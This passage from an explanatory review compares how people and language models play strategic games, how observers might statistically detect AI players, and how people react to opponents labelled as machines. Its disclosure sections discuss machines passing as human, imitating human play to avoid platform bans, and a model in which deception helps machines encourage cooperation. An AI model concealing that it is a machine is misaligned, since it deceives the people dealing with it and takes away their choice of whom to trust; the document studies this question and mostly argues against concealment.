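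People and all four models did well above chance against the simpler fixed bots. The three stronger models won more often than people, probably because they found the bots' patterns sooner. People who kept playing eventually won about as often as those models. GPT OSS 120B, the weakest of the four, got worse as its games went on. Neither people nor any model did much better than chance against the most complex fixed bot, and only the three stronger models did against the next two most complex. People and GPT OSS 120B won less than a third of their games against the two most difficult pattern-counting bots, so the bots were exploiting them. The stronger models stayed slightly above a third.

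The conditions were similar for people and models, but not identical. Before every move, each model received a written record of all the earlier rounds. People saw the result of each round and had to remember the earlier ones. Some of the gap may therefore come from memory, and a fairer comparison would give people the same record. On the other hand, the experimenters told people, but not the models, that their opponent's strategy was fixed.

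The researchers disclose that they all worked for Google during the study, and Google makes two of the models. They collected the model data in November and December 2025, and both companies have since released newer models.

### Readable models of each player

To find out how the players differed, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. Here the program's task was to predict a player's next move. The search went as follows:

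1. It began with a program that gave each move a probability of 1/3.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed changes to the code.
3. An optimiser fitted the new program's adjustable numbers, of which there could be at most ten, to some of the recorded games.
4. The system scored the program on how well it predicted other games and on how simple its code was.
5. Programs with good scores became examples for the next round of changes.

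The researchers ran this search separately for people and for each model, using half the games and testing on the other half. From each search they chose the simplest program whose test score was within 0.005 of the best.

The score is roughly the probability that a program typically gave to the move the player then made, so random guessing scores 0.333. *Strategic Thinking in LLMs vs. Humans*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the scores for predicting Gemini 2.5 Pro. The programs for the two Gemini models both scored 0.507, the one for GPT-5.1 scored 0.506, the one for people scored 0.476, and the one for GPT OSS 120B scored 0.403. The researchers refitted each program's numerical settings to the player it was predicting before comparing them, so the lower scores reflect differences in how the programs work, not just in their settings.

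The main difference is in what the programs record about the opponent.

| Player | What its program records about the opponent | Numbers needed | Does it also learn from moves it didn't make? | Does it tend to repeat its own last move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | How often each move occurs | 3 | No | Yes |
| GPT OSS 120B | How often each move occurs | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | How often each move follows each other move | 9 | Yes | Yes |
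| GPT-5.1 | How often each move follows each pair of moves | 27 | Yes | No |

Suppose a bot cycles through rock, paper and scissors. It plays each move a third of the time, so counting its moves doesn't help predict the next one. Recording which move follows which soon shows that paper comes after rock. People take longer but can still beat this bot, because their program also learns which of their own moves have worked after each combination of the two players' last moves.

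Wang and colleagues call these programs hypotheses that predict well, not necessarily descriptions of what goes on inside a person or a model, and other programs predicted almost as well. But the programs built for models predicted people significantly worse than the human program did, and the reverse was also true. This is strong evidence that the groups played this game differently. It is weaker evidence about any one person, because the human program describes an average and most participants played only one game. Wang and colleagues think expert players would probably track their opponents in more detail too.

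### Level-k reasoning

Players can also differ in how many steps ahead they reason. In a game called the beauty contest, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and picks 50 on average. A level-1 player expects the others to be level 0, and so picks two-thirds of 50, or about 33. A level-2 player expects 33s and picks 22. A level-k player picks

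50 × (2/3)^k,

which approaches the equilibrium of 0 as k grows.

The researchers interviewed in PsyPost's *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* used this game to compare people with machines because there are decades of human results for it. People's first guesses cluster near 37. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites a study by Alekseenko and colleagues (2025) in which language models guessed around 18, between level 2 and level 3. A person who has seen the game in an economics course might also guess 18.

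In rock-paper-scissors, the level of reasoning doesn't separate people from models. Every program that Wang and colleagues found predicts the opponent without allowing for the opponent predicting back, so people and models are both level-1 players. The stronger models keep better records of their opponents, but they don't reason at a higher level.

Teo, an independent researcher, argues that language models are *static* level-k players, meaning that training fixes how deeply a model reasons about a familiar kind of game and the model doesn't revise that depth from round to round. Teo tested this on Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, with 360 combinations of model size, randomness, numerical precision, training and wording.

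One of the two games was a public goods game. Four players each get 20 tokens per round for ten rounds and can put any number of them into a common pot, which pays every player 0.4 per token. Each contributed token therefore costs the contributor 0.6 overall but earns the group 1.6, so someone who cares only about their own payoff should contribute nothing. People usually start by contributing about half their tokens and then cut back.

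Qwen models of every size kept their contributions flat or raised them. They contributed more in a game with no fixed end than in one of known length, which suggests some grasp of strategy. But they didn't stop contributing when Teo told them which round was the last. Teo concludes that the models recall how players behave in a general type of game and don't work out what the current round implies.

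This may well be right about Qwen 2.5, but other models behave differently. Teo also cites a benchmark by Affonso (2026) of 25 models in 38 games, in which models did stop cooperating in the last round. The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* describes an older Gemini model that cooperated less the shorter the game was likely to be. Its cooperation rate fell to 2.2% when each round had a 75% chance of being the last. The three stronger models in the rock-paper-scissors study clearly learned about their opponents during play. An observer who relied on steady contributions to identify AI players would therefore miss many of them.

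### Deviations from equilibrium

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), another paper by Teo, tries to explain in general why people and models differ:

human choice = classical solution + δ

language model's choice = classical solution

The classical solution is what a player with unlimited powers of calculation would do, and δ (delta) is the human deviation from it. For example, in the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. The classical solution is to accept any positive offer, but people often reject offers below about 30%. Teo thinks a model trained on game theory textbooks can retrieve the classical solution without doing the calculation that people find hard. In unfamiliar games, Teo expects models to deviate from the classical solution too, but in a differently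 structured way from people.

Teo proposes four tests to tell the two kinds of deviation apart. In an invented example of one way to apply them, the classical solution to an auction is to bid 50, but a bidder bids 58.

- *Conditional dependence.* Does the extra 8 change with the circumstances, such as whether she knows the other bidders' names?
- *Distributional asymmetry.* Over many auctions, does she bid too high more often than too low?
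- *Path-dependence under repetition.* Does she bid more after losing?
- *Paraphrase-robustness.* Does she still bid 58 when the auctioneer explains the same rules in different words?

These are one independent researcher's proposals, so it's too early to rely on them to identify anyone. The theory does make testable predictions, including that deviations will differ by at least half a standard deviation between games where players face named opponents and games where they see only group totals.

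Teo's own survey of fifteen earlier comparisons includes a case that fits the theory poorly. The classical solution to a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect, but Brookins and DeBacker (2023) found that GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. The model therefore deviated from the classical solution more often than people did, even though the game is probably the best known in the textbooks.

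The survey also shows how much the comparison depends on the game. Mei and colleagues (2024) compared GPT models with a database of 88,595 people and found that, on average, the models' behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of a randomly chosen person. That result is now mostly of historical interest because the models are old. Akata and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 and other models did well in repeated games that reward self-interest, such as versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The models did poorly in the Battle of the Sexes, where both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one.

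### Language models as stand-ins for people

Differences between the average behaviour of humans and language models matter a lot to researchers who use the models in place of human subjects. The models are cheaper and always available, so a researcher can try dozens of designs before recruiting anyone. But the results are informative about people only if the models play as people would.

A model can match the average human choice without reproducing the different ways people reason. Suppose half of a group of people guess 22 in the beauty contest and the other half guess 33. A model that always guesses 27 or 28 has about the same average. Raising the model's temperature, the setting that makes its output more random, would only spread its guesses around one centre. It wouldn't produce two groups that reason differently. Teo's experiments suggest the same problem, since changing the settings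 recovered some of the spread in human choices but not the reasoning that produces it.

This could lead to bad advice. For example, an organisation might want to know whether a shared fund needs penalties for people who don't pay in. If it tested the idea on the Qwen models, they would probably keep contributing without penalties, and the organisation might decide that penalties were unnecessary. A human group would be more likely to contribute less over time.

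According to Teo's survey, Kolluri and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on responses from past social-science experiments, and its answers were 36% closer to the human distribution than the original model's. Teo nevertheless thinks models can reliably stand in for people only where people deviate little from the classical solution. For now that is a sensible rule for strategic games, though it seems too pessimistic about what training might achieve. Language models are useful for trying out an experiment's design, but researchers who want to know how strongly people will respond still need to check against human players in the same game.

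### From group averages to a single player

The Prisoner's Dilemma figures also show how little an observer can learn from one move. Suppose that 30% of the players on some platform are AI systems, which behave like GPT-3.5, and the rest are people. The odds that a player is an AI system are then 3 to 7. Bayes' rule gives the odds after seeing a move:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the move from an AI / probability of the move from a person).

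If the player cooperates, the ratio in brackets is 0.65 / 0.37, or about 1.76, which raises the probability of an AI player from 30% to 43%. If the player defects, the probability falls to 19%. Even though the two groups' cooperation rates differ by 28 percentage points, the observer can't say with any confidence which kind of player this is.

Better evidence can change that. In an invented example, the observer sees three independent signs, each three times as likely from an AI system as from a person. The odds become

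3/7 × 3 × 3 × 3 ≈ 11.6,

which is a probability of about 92%.

Now suppose AI systems learn to imitate people, and each sign becomes only 1.1 times as likely from an AI system. Three signs then give

3/7 × 1.1³ ≈ 0.57,

or about 36%, hardly more than the observer started with. Getting back to 92% takes about 35 independent signs.

In the rock-paper-scissors study, the Gemini program gave Gemini's moves a typical probability of 0.507 and the human program gave them 0.476, a ratio of about 1.07 per move. Multiplied over a 300-round game, that ratio would favour the Gemini program by more than 100 million to 1. But this shows only that Gemini's program describes Gemini better than the average person's program does. A particular person with a good memory might also fit Gemini's program better, and the calculation would then wrongly classify her as a machine with high apparent confidence.

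The signs also have to be independent, which successive moves by one player usually aren't. Suppose 37% of people always cooperate and the rest never do, while an AI system cooperates with probability 0.65 on each move, independently of the others. The averages are the same as before. If a player cooperates ten times in a row, an observer who treats each move as separate evidence will wrongly calculate that an AI system is about 280 times as likely as a person to do this. The chance of ten cooperative moves is 0.37 for a person and 0.65¹⁰, or about 0.013, for the AI system, so a person is about 27 times as likely to play this way.

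To avoid that mistake, the observer needs to know how much people differ from one another and how consistent each person is. Averages alone don't contain this information. A dataset in which most people played only once doesn't either, because nobody can use it to check whether the same person would play the same way next week.

Imitating human play isn't difficult either, because a program that predicts human moves can also choose moves. When Wang and colleagues drew moves from their programs in the situations that real players had faced, the win rates came close to the real ones. A machine that used the program modelling human play would win less than it could, because it would be slower to spot patterns. This may discourage imitation where only winning matters, but a machine's owner might gladly accept winning less if the platform bans machines.

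### Chess and known engines

Chess is the best-known case in which moves alone can be good evidence that a machine chose them. Chess programs, called engines, are much stronger than any human player. An investigator who suspects that a player is using one can run an engine on the same positions and count how often the player chose the engine's top-ranked move.

In a hypothetical example, an investigator examines 200 positions, leaving out memorised openings and positions with only one sensible move. Honest players with the suspect's rating match the engine 55% of the time, so the investigator expects 110 matches, with a standard deviation of about 7. The suspect matches it 140 times, more than four standard deviations above that. Roughly one honest player in 100,000 would match the engine this often by chance.

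The strength of this evidence depends on how many people the investigator checks. Among a million honest players, around ten would have a result like this. An investigator who already had a reason to suspect the player can give the same result much more weight. Careful cheats are hard to catch. A player who consults the engine for only 10 of the 200 moves will add four or five matches on average, which is well within normal variation, although those ten moves may decide several games.

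The method works because the investigator can reproduce what the machine would have done. A player's rating also helps, because it gives a good estimate of how well she plays on her own.

Observers of the seller account don't know which program she might be using or what instructions it has, and they can't see the costs and stock levels it takes into account. They also have no agreed best price to compare with hers, and no rating for how well she would set prices alone. But a market that supplied its own pricing program could run it on the market's records and check whether an account's prices always matched the result, as Normann and colleagues could with the algorithm in their pricing experiment. Even a perfect match wouldn't rule out a person if the program's rule were simple enough to follow by hand.

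### Different models, prompts and games

AI systems often differ more from one another than they do, on average, from people. In Affonso's benchmark, the rate of cooperation varied 48-fold across models. In the rock-paper-scissors study, GPT OSS 120B tracked its opponents much as people do, and GPT-5.1 was the only model that didn't tend to repeat its own last move. An observer who took repetition as a sign of a human player would have mistaken the other three models for people.

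A sign can also reverse its meaning within a few years. Wang and colleagues contrast their results with those of Fan and colleagues (2024), who found that in a ten-round version of the game, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did no better than random play and GPT-4 did worse than people. Weak play against a predictable opponent was then a sign of a machine, but by late 2025, with the stronger models, it had become a sign of a person.

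Instructions and settings also affect how a model plays. Multiplying all the rock-paper-scissors payoffs by ten doesn't change the best strategy, but it lowered the score of the program for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.491 to 0.462. Wang and colleagues reasonably take this small drop as a sign that the program is robust. Teo found that Qwen models trained to follow instructions opened with higher contributions than those without this training, and that a higher temperature also raised opening contributions. Reducing the models' numerical precision had no clear effect.

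Even a small change to the game can change how models compare with people. Alekseenko and colleagues found that models were more sophisticated than people in the usual beauty contest but failed to find the best strategy in the two-player version. There, the lower number always wins, so 0 is the best choice whatever the other player does.

It is hard to know how often AI players show a given sign, because the rate depends on which models are in use. Suppose that one model shows a sign 60% of the time, another 5%, and people 20%. If a platform's AI players are evenly divided between the two models, they show the sign 32.5% of the time, which makes it weak evidence of a machine. If they all switch to the second model, the sign becomes evidence of a person. An observer would have to keep testing current models in the same game, and would still have to guess which ones people were using.

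### People who follow AI advice

If a seller accepts every price a program recommends, her prices will look like the program's. A method that identifies machines by their moves will then label her account an AI, although she could have rejected any recommendation.

If she follows only some of the advice, her prices will be a mixture of the AI's choices and her own. In an invented example, 30% of players are AI systems, 35% are unaided people and 35% are people who follow an AI's advice half the time, deciding afresh on each occasion. An AI system shows a certain sign 60% of the time and an unaided person shows it 20% of the time, so a person with advice shows it 40% of the time. After three independent signs, the probabilities are as follows.

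| Type of player | Before the signs | After three signs |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 30% | 72% |
| Person with AI advice | 35% | 25% |
| Unaided person | 35% | 3% |

As in the earlier example, each sign is three times as likely from an AI system as from an unaided person. But the probability that the player is an AI system is now 72% instead of 92%, because the people advised by an AI system share some of its behaviour. The observer can be almost sure that an AI system influenced the moves, but much less sure that no person was involved.

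An analyst can also mistake a program for a person. If a seller writes a program to follow her own pricing habits, its prices will show a human pattern even while she is asleep.

More data would help distinguish an AI system from a seller who follows its advice half the time, but not from one who has never rejected a recommendation, because their prices would be identical until the seller first disagreed.

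## How people act when they believe the other player is a machine

A kettle seller who thinks a program sets his rival's prices may undercut her more or less often than he otherwise would, even if she chooses every price herself. If he does, his belief is a cause of his prices, separate from how she actually sets hers.

In a causal graph, an opponent's true type (human or machine) can influence a player in two ways. It affects how the opponent moves, and the player responds to those moves. It also affects the label, meaning whatever the player hears or guesses about the opponent, which shapes her belief and so her choices. If people cooperate less with machines, the reason may be that machines play badly or that people treat anything called a machine differently. An experimenter can separate these explanations by setting the label independently of the true type, which removes the arrow from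 type to label.

### Varying only the label

The most direct way to separate the effect of believing the other player is a machine from the effect of how that player behaves is to lie to some participants. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma online, 350 against another person and 348 against a program. The researchers told roughly half of each group the truth about their opponent and told the rest the opposite. Comparing people who faced the same kind of opponent but were told different things gives the effect of the belief, while comparing people who were told the same thing but faced different opponents gives the effect of how the opponents played.

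Many economists refuse to deceive participants, so they won't tell them that a human player is a machine. They can instead program a machine to copy choices that people made in the same game. They can then truthfully tell participants that they are playing a machine, even though it plays as people do.

Both designs hold the opponent's policy fixed, but its moves can still vary. In a repeated game, someone who distrusts a machine may defect early, and the machine may retaliate, so by the fiftieth round the two groups will have seen different behaviour from the same program. The label still caused the whole difference between the groups, but part of its effect came through the opponent's reactions. Single-round games avoid this problem.

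### Computer players before language models

Economists have used computer players for over fifty years, mostly as a laboratory tool. March's *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reviews 90 such experiments, 54 of which compare play with and without computers. The journal version is *Strategic interactions between humans and artificial intelligence* (2021). The review's main conclusion is that people generally act more selfishly and more rationally when they play computers, and often learn to exploit them. In public goods games, for example, people contributed about 50% less when the other players were computers.

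Most of this is weak evidence about the effect of the label itself. Around half the studies used programs that followed an equilibrium strategy, and most of those told participants exactly what the strategy was. These participants knew that their opponent was a machine and also how it would play. Knowing that it couldn't respond to kindness gave them one less reason to be kind.

A few studies come closer to isolating the effect of believing that the other player is a machine. In an auction experiment by Teubner and others (2015), computers repeated bids that people had made in an earlier session, and participants knew only that they were bidding against computers. These participants were less emotionally aroused than people bidding against people, and bid less. But Chen and others (2018) found no difference in a matching market where 39 computer players drew on earlier participants' choices.

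Farjam and Kirchkamp (2018) showed that believing a machine might be present can affect how people trade, even when there is no machine. They ran two asset markets with only human traders. The traders in one market knew this, while those in the other thought computers might be trading too. Price bubbles were smaller in the second market.

Who gets the computer's winnings also affects how people play. Usually nobody does, so keeping money from a computer hurts no one except perhaps the experimenter. When Yamakawa and Okano (2016) paid the earnings of some computers to people, contributions to the public good rose.

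### Mistrust or exploitation

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues used S++, a program that learns during play. It rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes persistent defection. Participants cooperated with S++ 46% of the time and with other people 41% of the time, averaged over those told their partner was a person and those told it was a machine.

The label made no significant difference in the first round. In the second and third rounds, participants cooperated less with a supposed bot regardless of what it had done so far, and over the whole game they cooperated about ten percentage points less. S++ got more cooperation than real people did when it passed as a person, but less when participants knew what it was. In the latter case, it caught up late in the game only because cooperation between people had declined. The lower cooperation also affected how S++ played, because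 it keeps a running estimate of the payoff it can expect and is less likely to try for mutual cooperation when that estimate is lower. The estimate fell further when participants knew they were playing a program.

A person might cooperate less with a machine because she expects it to defect, or because she expects it to cooperate and doesn't mind taking advantage of it. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) set out to distinguish these explanations in *Algorithm exploitation*. They told participants that an AI system was being developed to reason similarly to humans, which was true in that its choices copied human play. Each game lasted one round, and the researchers asked participants what they expected the other player to do.

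In the trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player. The second player could then share, giving them 70 each, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. 403 people played this game, and just over 200 played each of three other games.

| Game and role | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
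|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, moving first | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, moving second | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

None of the differences in expectations was statistically significant. The largest drop in cooperation came among second movers in the trust game, who already knew that the other player had trusted them, so mistrust can't explain it. Among participants in the Prisoner's Dilemma who expected the other player to cooperate, 71% cooperated with a person but only 54% with an AI.

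The Stag Hunt results suggest that participants were after their own gain rather than trying to beat a machine. In that game, a player who defects against a cooperator finishes ahead of the other player but earns 50 points instead of 100. The overall drop in cooperation was small and not significant. Karpus and colleagues also found that people felt guilty about exploiting humans but not AI.

Such exploitation probably isn't a fixed feature of human nature, because *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports that it doesn't appear in every culture.

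### Language models as opponents

These studies used scripted or specialised programs, and people may hold different beliefs about a chatbot they use every day. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a three-player beauty contest, in which each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess. Each student played once against two other students and once against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The average guess was 29 against students and 23 against the models. The share of students who guessed zero, the equilibrium, was 4.2% against students and 15.3% against the models.

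Of the 11 students who guessed zero against the models, six said the models would be able to reason their way to zero. Another four expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number and splitting the prize. Both models guessed 50. The students were wrong about these models, but zero still won because any number below 50 beats two guesses of 50.

The evidence is fairly thin. Every student played the human rounds first, so some may have guessed lower against the models because they had had more time to think about the game. In one of the four sessions, the relevant human round was also the first task. Without that session, the difference between the averages shrinks to 4.1 and is no longer statistically significant. The students who reasoned best seemed especially likely to choose zero against the models, but this result is not significant at the usual threshold either. The paper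 also gives the size of that group as 12 in one place and 17 in another.

A much larger experiment found that people viewed language models less favorably. In the main part of *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five two-player games. ChatGPT sometimes decided for one of the players, who still received the money. In four of the six groups, the other player gave one answer in case a person was deciding and another in case ChatGPT was. They gave both without seeing any moves, so only their beliefs about the opponent could make the answers differ.

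In the trust game, 74% trusted a person and 62% trusted ChatGPT. With ChatGPT instead of a person, cooperation fell from 56% to 49% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and from 76% to 70% in the Stag Hunt. People also offered less in the ultimatum game and found it harder to coordinate. Telling them that ChatGPT would follow the other player's stated preferences made no difference. Asking people for both answers side by side may have encouraged them to give different ones, so the gaps might be smaller if each person faced only one kind of opponent.

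Dvorak and colleagues' participants rated AI as less trustworthy and less cooperative than people, while Karpus and colleagues' participants expected about the same from both. The difference is probably due to what the researchers told them. Karpus and colleagues described their AI as "developed to reason similarly to humans", which makes it sound like a person, whereas Dvorak and colleagues' participants had to rely on their own impressions of ChatGPT. The effect of telling players they face a machine seems to depend on what they believe about that kind of machine. But the lack of a human beneficiary can't be the whole reason people treat machines worse, because a real person received ChatGPT's earnings in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment.

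The human players' low expectations of ChatGPT were mostly mistaken. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) reports that ChatGPT usually made cooperative and generous choices, except in the coordination game, where it rarely picked the answer that most people would expect.

### A trust game with a hidden type

Outside the laboratory, players often have no reliable label telling them whether the other player is a person or a machine. Game theorists call this a game of incomplete information, in which at least one player has a *type* that affects how she plays and that the others can't see. They model it as if each player's type were first drawn at random, with probabilities that everyone knows, and revealed only to that player. Each player then chooses what is best on average across the others' possible types.

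In an invented example, a sender can pay 10 to trust a stranger on a platform. The stranger then receives 30 and either returns 20 or keeps everything. Humans return the 20 with probability 0.7 and machines with probability 0.3. If the stranger is human with probability h, the chance of getting the 20 back is

0.7h + 0.3(1 − h) = 0.3 + 0.4h,

so the sender's average profit is

20(0.3 + 0.4h) − 10 = 8h − 4.

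Sending money therefore pays only if more than half of strangers are human. If 60% are human, the sender gains 0.8 on average, but if only 40% are, she would lose 0.8 on average, so she keeps her money. Human strangers then receive nothing, although they are as reliable as before and trusting a known human would earn her an average of 4.

Who gains from revealing which players are human and which are machines depends on whether humans make up more or less than half of the players on the platform. A trusted human keeps 10 with probability 0.7 and 30 with probability 0.3, an average of 16. A trusted machine earns its owner an average of 24, because it returns the money less often.

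| Average gain | 60% human, types hidden | 60% human, types revealed | 40% human, types hidden | 40% human, types revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Human stranger | 16 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Machine's owner | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone, per encounter | 20 | 12 | 0 | 8 |

When most strangers are human, machines' owners gain by hiding that their machines are machines, senders would gain from knowing which strangers are human, and the human strangers gain nothing by revealing themselves. When most strangers are machines, senders and human strangers both gain from disclosure, and the machines' owners lose nothing because nobody was trusting their machines anyway.

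Human players can't solve the problem just by saying that they are human, because a machine can say so too. There is some evidence that people discount such claims. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Gruetzner, 2026), participants could pay to reduce the earnings of others who had used a language model for a task. Punishment rose with actual use, but people who only reported that they hadn't used the model received harsher punishment than people who actually hadn't.

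Proof of being human would work if machines couldn't copy it, but it would also affect people who don't use it. Suppose a platform has 60 humans and 40 machines. Once more than 20 of the humans have proved that they are human, machines outnumber humans among those without proof, and senders stop trusting anyone in that group.

In this example, trust collapses all at once because every sender has the same beliefs. Real senders would disagree about h and about how machines behave, so trust would probably decline more gradually.

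Experiments also show that a hidden machine can increase cooperation. March describes one by Andreoni and Miller (1993), in which participants in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma had a known chance of meeting a computer that played tit for tat. People cooperated more when that chance was higher. Theory predicts this because cooperating keeps a tit-for-tat player cooperative, and even a human opponent benefits from imitating such a player for a while. In both games, people's behavior depends on whether they think the machine will reciprocate.

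When people don't know whether they are facing a person or a language model, they may not weigh the two possibilities at all. In two of the groups in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, participants couldn't tell whether the other player had delegated to ChatGPT. Players delegated 41% of the time. Comparable groups that knew who was deciding scored 0.71 when facing a person and 0.63 when facing ChatGPT, on an index of how much participants' choices contributed to payoffs. If the participants who couldn't tell had weighed the two possibilities by how often each occurred, they would have scored about 0.68. They scored 0.71, as if they were sure of facing a person, even though they said they expected others to delegate.

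Similarly, Normann and Sternberg (2021) found in a laboratory market that uncertainty about whether an algorithm was present did not significantly affect collusion, although people seemed to see algorithms as more disruptive. So not knowing whether a machine is present may reduce trust less than the example suggests, at least until people start thinking about the possibility.

### Whether machines should reveal themselves

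The bottom row of the table explains much of the disagreement about disclosure. Each act of trust turns 10 into 30, whoever receives it. On a platform that is 60% human, the total gain per encounter is 20 when the types are hidden and 12 when they are revealed. Someone who values the total will therefore prefer hiding, while someone who thinks senders are entitled to decide whom they trust will prefer disclosure, which also triples what senders earn.

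Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues take seriously the case for hiding that a player is a bot. In their experiment, people who cooperated more also earned more, so the bot label, which reduced cooperation, also lowered people's earnings. They told another 190 people, truthfully, that they were playing a bot and that people do better if they treat it as if it were human. This made essentially no difference. The researchers compare concealment to orchestra auditions held behind a screen so that a jury's prejudice doesn't stop it from choosing the best player. Concealment would benefit the people who deal with the machine; the researchers don't think anyone owes the machine fairness.

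Autonomy, respect and dignity are reasons against letting a machine pass as human. When Google demonstrated Duplex, a voice assistant that could book appointments by phone while passing as a person, critics called it deceitful. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues agree that the people who deal with a machine must decide whether it may pass as human. But a machine can't ask for their permission without revealing that it is a machine, so people would have to agree to a general policy in advance.

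That makes the case for hiding that a player is a machine much weaker. In the experiment, people did well when a program as cooperative as S++ passed as human. But a policy of letting all machines pass as human would also protect machines like those in the trust example, where the sender loses 4 on average each time she trusts one, and nobody could identify these machines beforehand.

Disclosure also helps people only if their beliefs about machines are roughly right. Suppose machines in the trust game return the money 70% of the time, but senders still think they return it only 30% of the time. Each time a sender refuses to trust a labelled machine, she gives up an average profit of 4. This seems close to what happened with ChatGPT in most of the games Dvorak and colleagues used.

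A more informative label might fix this. The message in the failed attempt described how to treat the bot but not what it would do. A label such as "This is a program, and it has returned the money in 70% of cases" would give the sender the information she needs. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest testing a similar label that describes the bot's tendency to cooperate. Such a label may not be enough, since their participants kept their bias through 50 rounds of play with a bot. It also wouldn't stop the people in Karpus's experiments who expected the machine to cooperate and exploited it for that reason.

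Less cooperation isn't always a loss. A second mover who takes 100 points from an AI instead of sharing 70 is better off, and nobody is worse off if nobody receives the AI's points. But if the AI acts for a principal, the principal bears the loss.

### Populations of people and machines

Experiments usually last an hour or two, so they can't show how people's habits will change after years among machines. Researchers use mathematical models of mixed populations to study this instead. In a typical model, players representing machines follow a fixed rule, while players representing people tend to copy whoever is earning more. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, review models in which a small share of machines that always cooperate is enough to stabilise cooperation among everyone else, although this depends on how strongly people copy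 success. The general idea has some experimental support, since a few bots that behaved partly at random helped groups of people coordinate on a network.

*Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2023) includes disclosure in such a model. People play the ultimatum game, and each has an amount she offers from the pot and a minimum she will accept. When people play only each other and know nothing about one another's past decisions, copying drives both amounts towards zero.

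The machines try to make people fairer. They are more likely to accept higher offers, and they try to offer each person exactly her minimum, so someone who demands more gets more. The model has three possible long-run outcomes:

- People become fairer to everyone.
- The machines have no lasting effect, and both numbers still fall to zero.
- People make fair offers to machines but reject every offer from one another. Demanding more pays off against the machines, so people's minimums rise above anything that other people offer.

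The last outcome would be hard to find in a short experiment, which is a good reason to build such models. It also shows how a machine can worsen relations between people who never mistake it for a person.

Cimpeanu and Stewart model disclosure by assuming that people who know they are facing a machine multiply their offer by 1 + c and their minimum by 1 + d, where c and d can be positive or negative. They find that machines can often achieve the best results without deceiving anyone. In a second game, where players can give up some of their own payoff to help someone else, deception tends to make it easier for the machines to encourage cooperation.

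The model doesn't set values for c and d, but the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues gives rough estimates. Average offers fell from 4.81 to 4.53 when ChatGPT was responding, so c is about −0.06. The average minimum rose from 4.12 to 4.17 when ChatGPT made the offer, so d is about 0.01. These estimates come from single encounters with one system that acted for a person, so they may not apply to machines acting for themselves. They also don't show whether the reaction fades with experience, though the model treats both numbers as constant.

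Other assumptions have less support, namely that the machines can infer how each person plays and that people are extremely good at noticing who earns more. In the main simulations, someone whose average payoff is a thousandth of the pot lower than another player's copies that player with probability 0.88. Real people rarely know what strangers earn, let alone that precisely.

Han and colleagues point to further gaps. Most of these models ignore differences in how people see machines, and nobody has yet worked out how to connect short experiments to long-run changes in a population. The models also usually treat machines as independent of one another, which is unrealistic when one company supplies many of them. Suppose a supplier's update raised every machine's chance of returning the money in the trust game from 0.3 to 0.5. The sender's average profit would become 4h, so trusting strangers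 would be profitable however few of them were human. But senders who had already stopped trusting strangers could not learn of the change from experience.

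## Measuring effects on humans when some participants are AI

Suppose a dating site wants to know whether success stories encourage people to join its discussions. It shows the stories to a random half of its accounts and compares them with the other half. Random assignment makes the halves alike on average in everything else, including the share of accounts that AI systems run. But the AI accounts are still in both halves, so the comparison measures the average effect on all accounts, while the site wants to know the effect on people. If a share q of the accounts is human,

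average effect = q × (effect on humans) + (1 − q) × (effect on AIs).

In *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems*, Overman, Shirani and Bayati (2026) simulated a site like this with 200 users, half of them AI. On a scale from 0 to 4, the stories raised human engagement by 0.505 and lowered AI engagement by 0.418, so the average effect across all users was only 0.043. A manager who saw that figure would probably drop the stories, although the simulated humans responded well to them.

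The average also depends on the share of accounts that are AI. If each group's reaction stayed the same, the average effect would be 0.41 on a site with 10% AI accounts and −0.05 on a site with 60%. A site whose share of AI accounts changed could therefore get opposite results in two years even if people reacted the same way in both.

Interference, the effect of one participant's treatment on another's outcome, is a separate problem because it can make an experiment misestimate the effect of treating everyone. Suppose that reading a story leads a user to write 0.2 more replies, and that if everyone saw the stories, livelier discussions would add another 0.3 replies per user. In an experiment that treats half the users, livelier discussions add about 0.15 replies per user, whether or not the user sees the stories. Treated users gain about 0.35 replies and untreated users about 0.15, so the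 difference between the groups is 0.2, but showing the stories to everyone would add 0.5 replies per user.

Researchers can correct for interference more easily if they know who influences whom. Platforms often lack this information, partly because people also talk to each other elsewhere.

### The simulated site

All 200 users were the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with different instructions. The simulated humans were "generally optimistic", while the AIs were jaded about dating. The simulated humans were also set to produce more random output.

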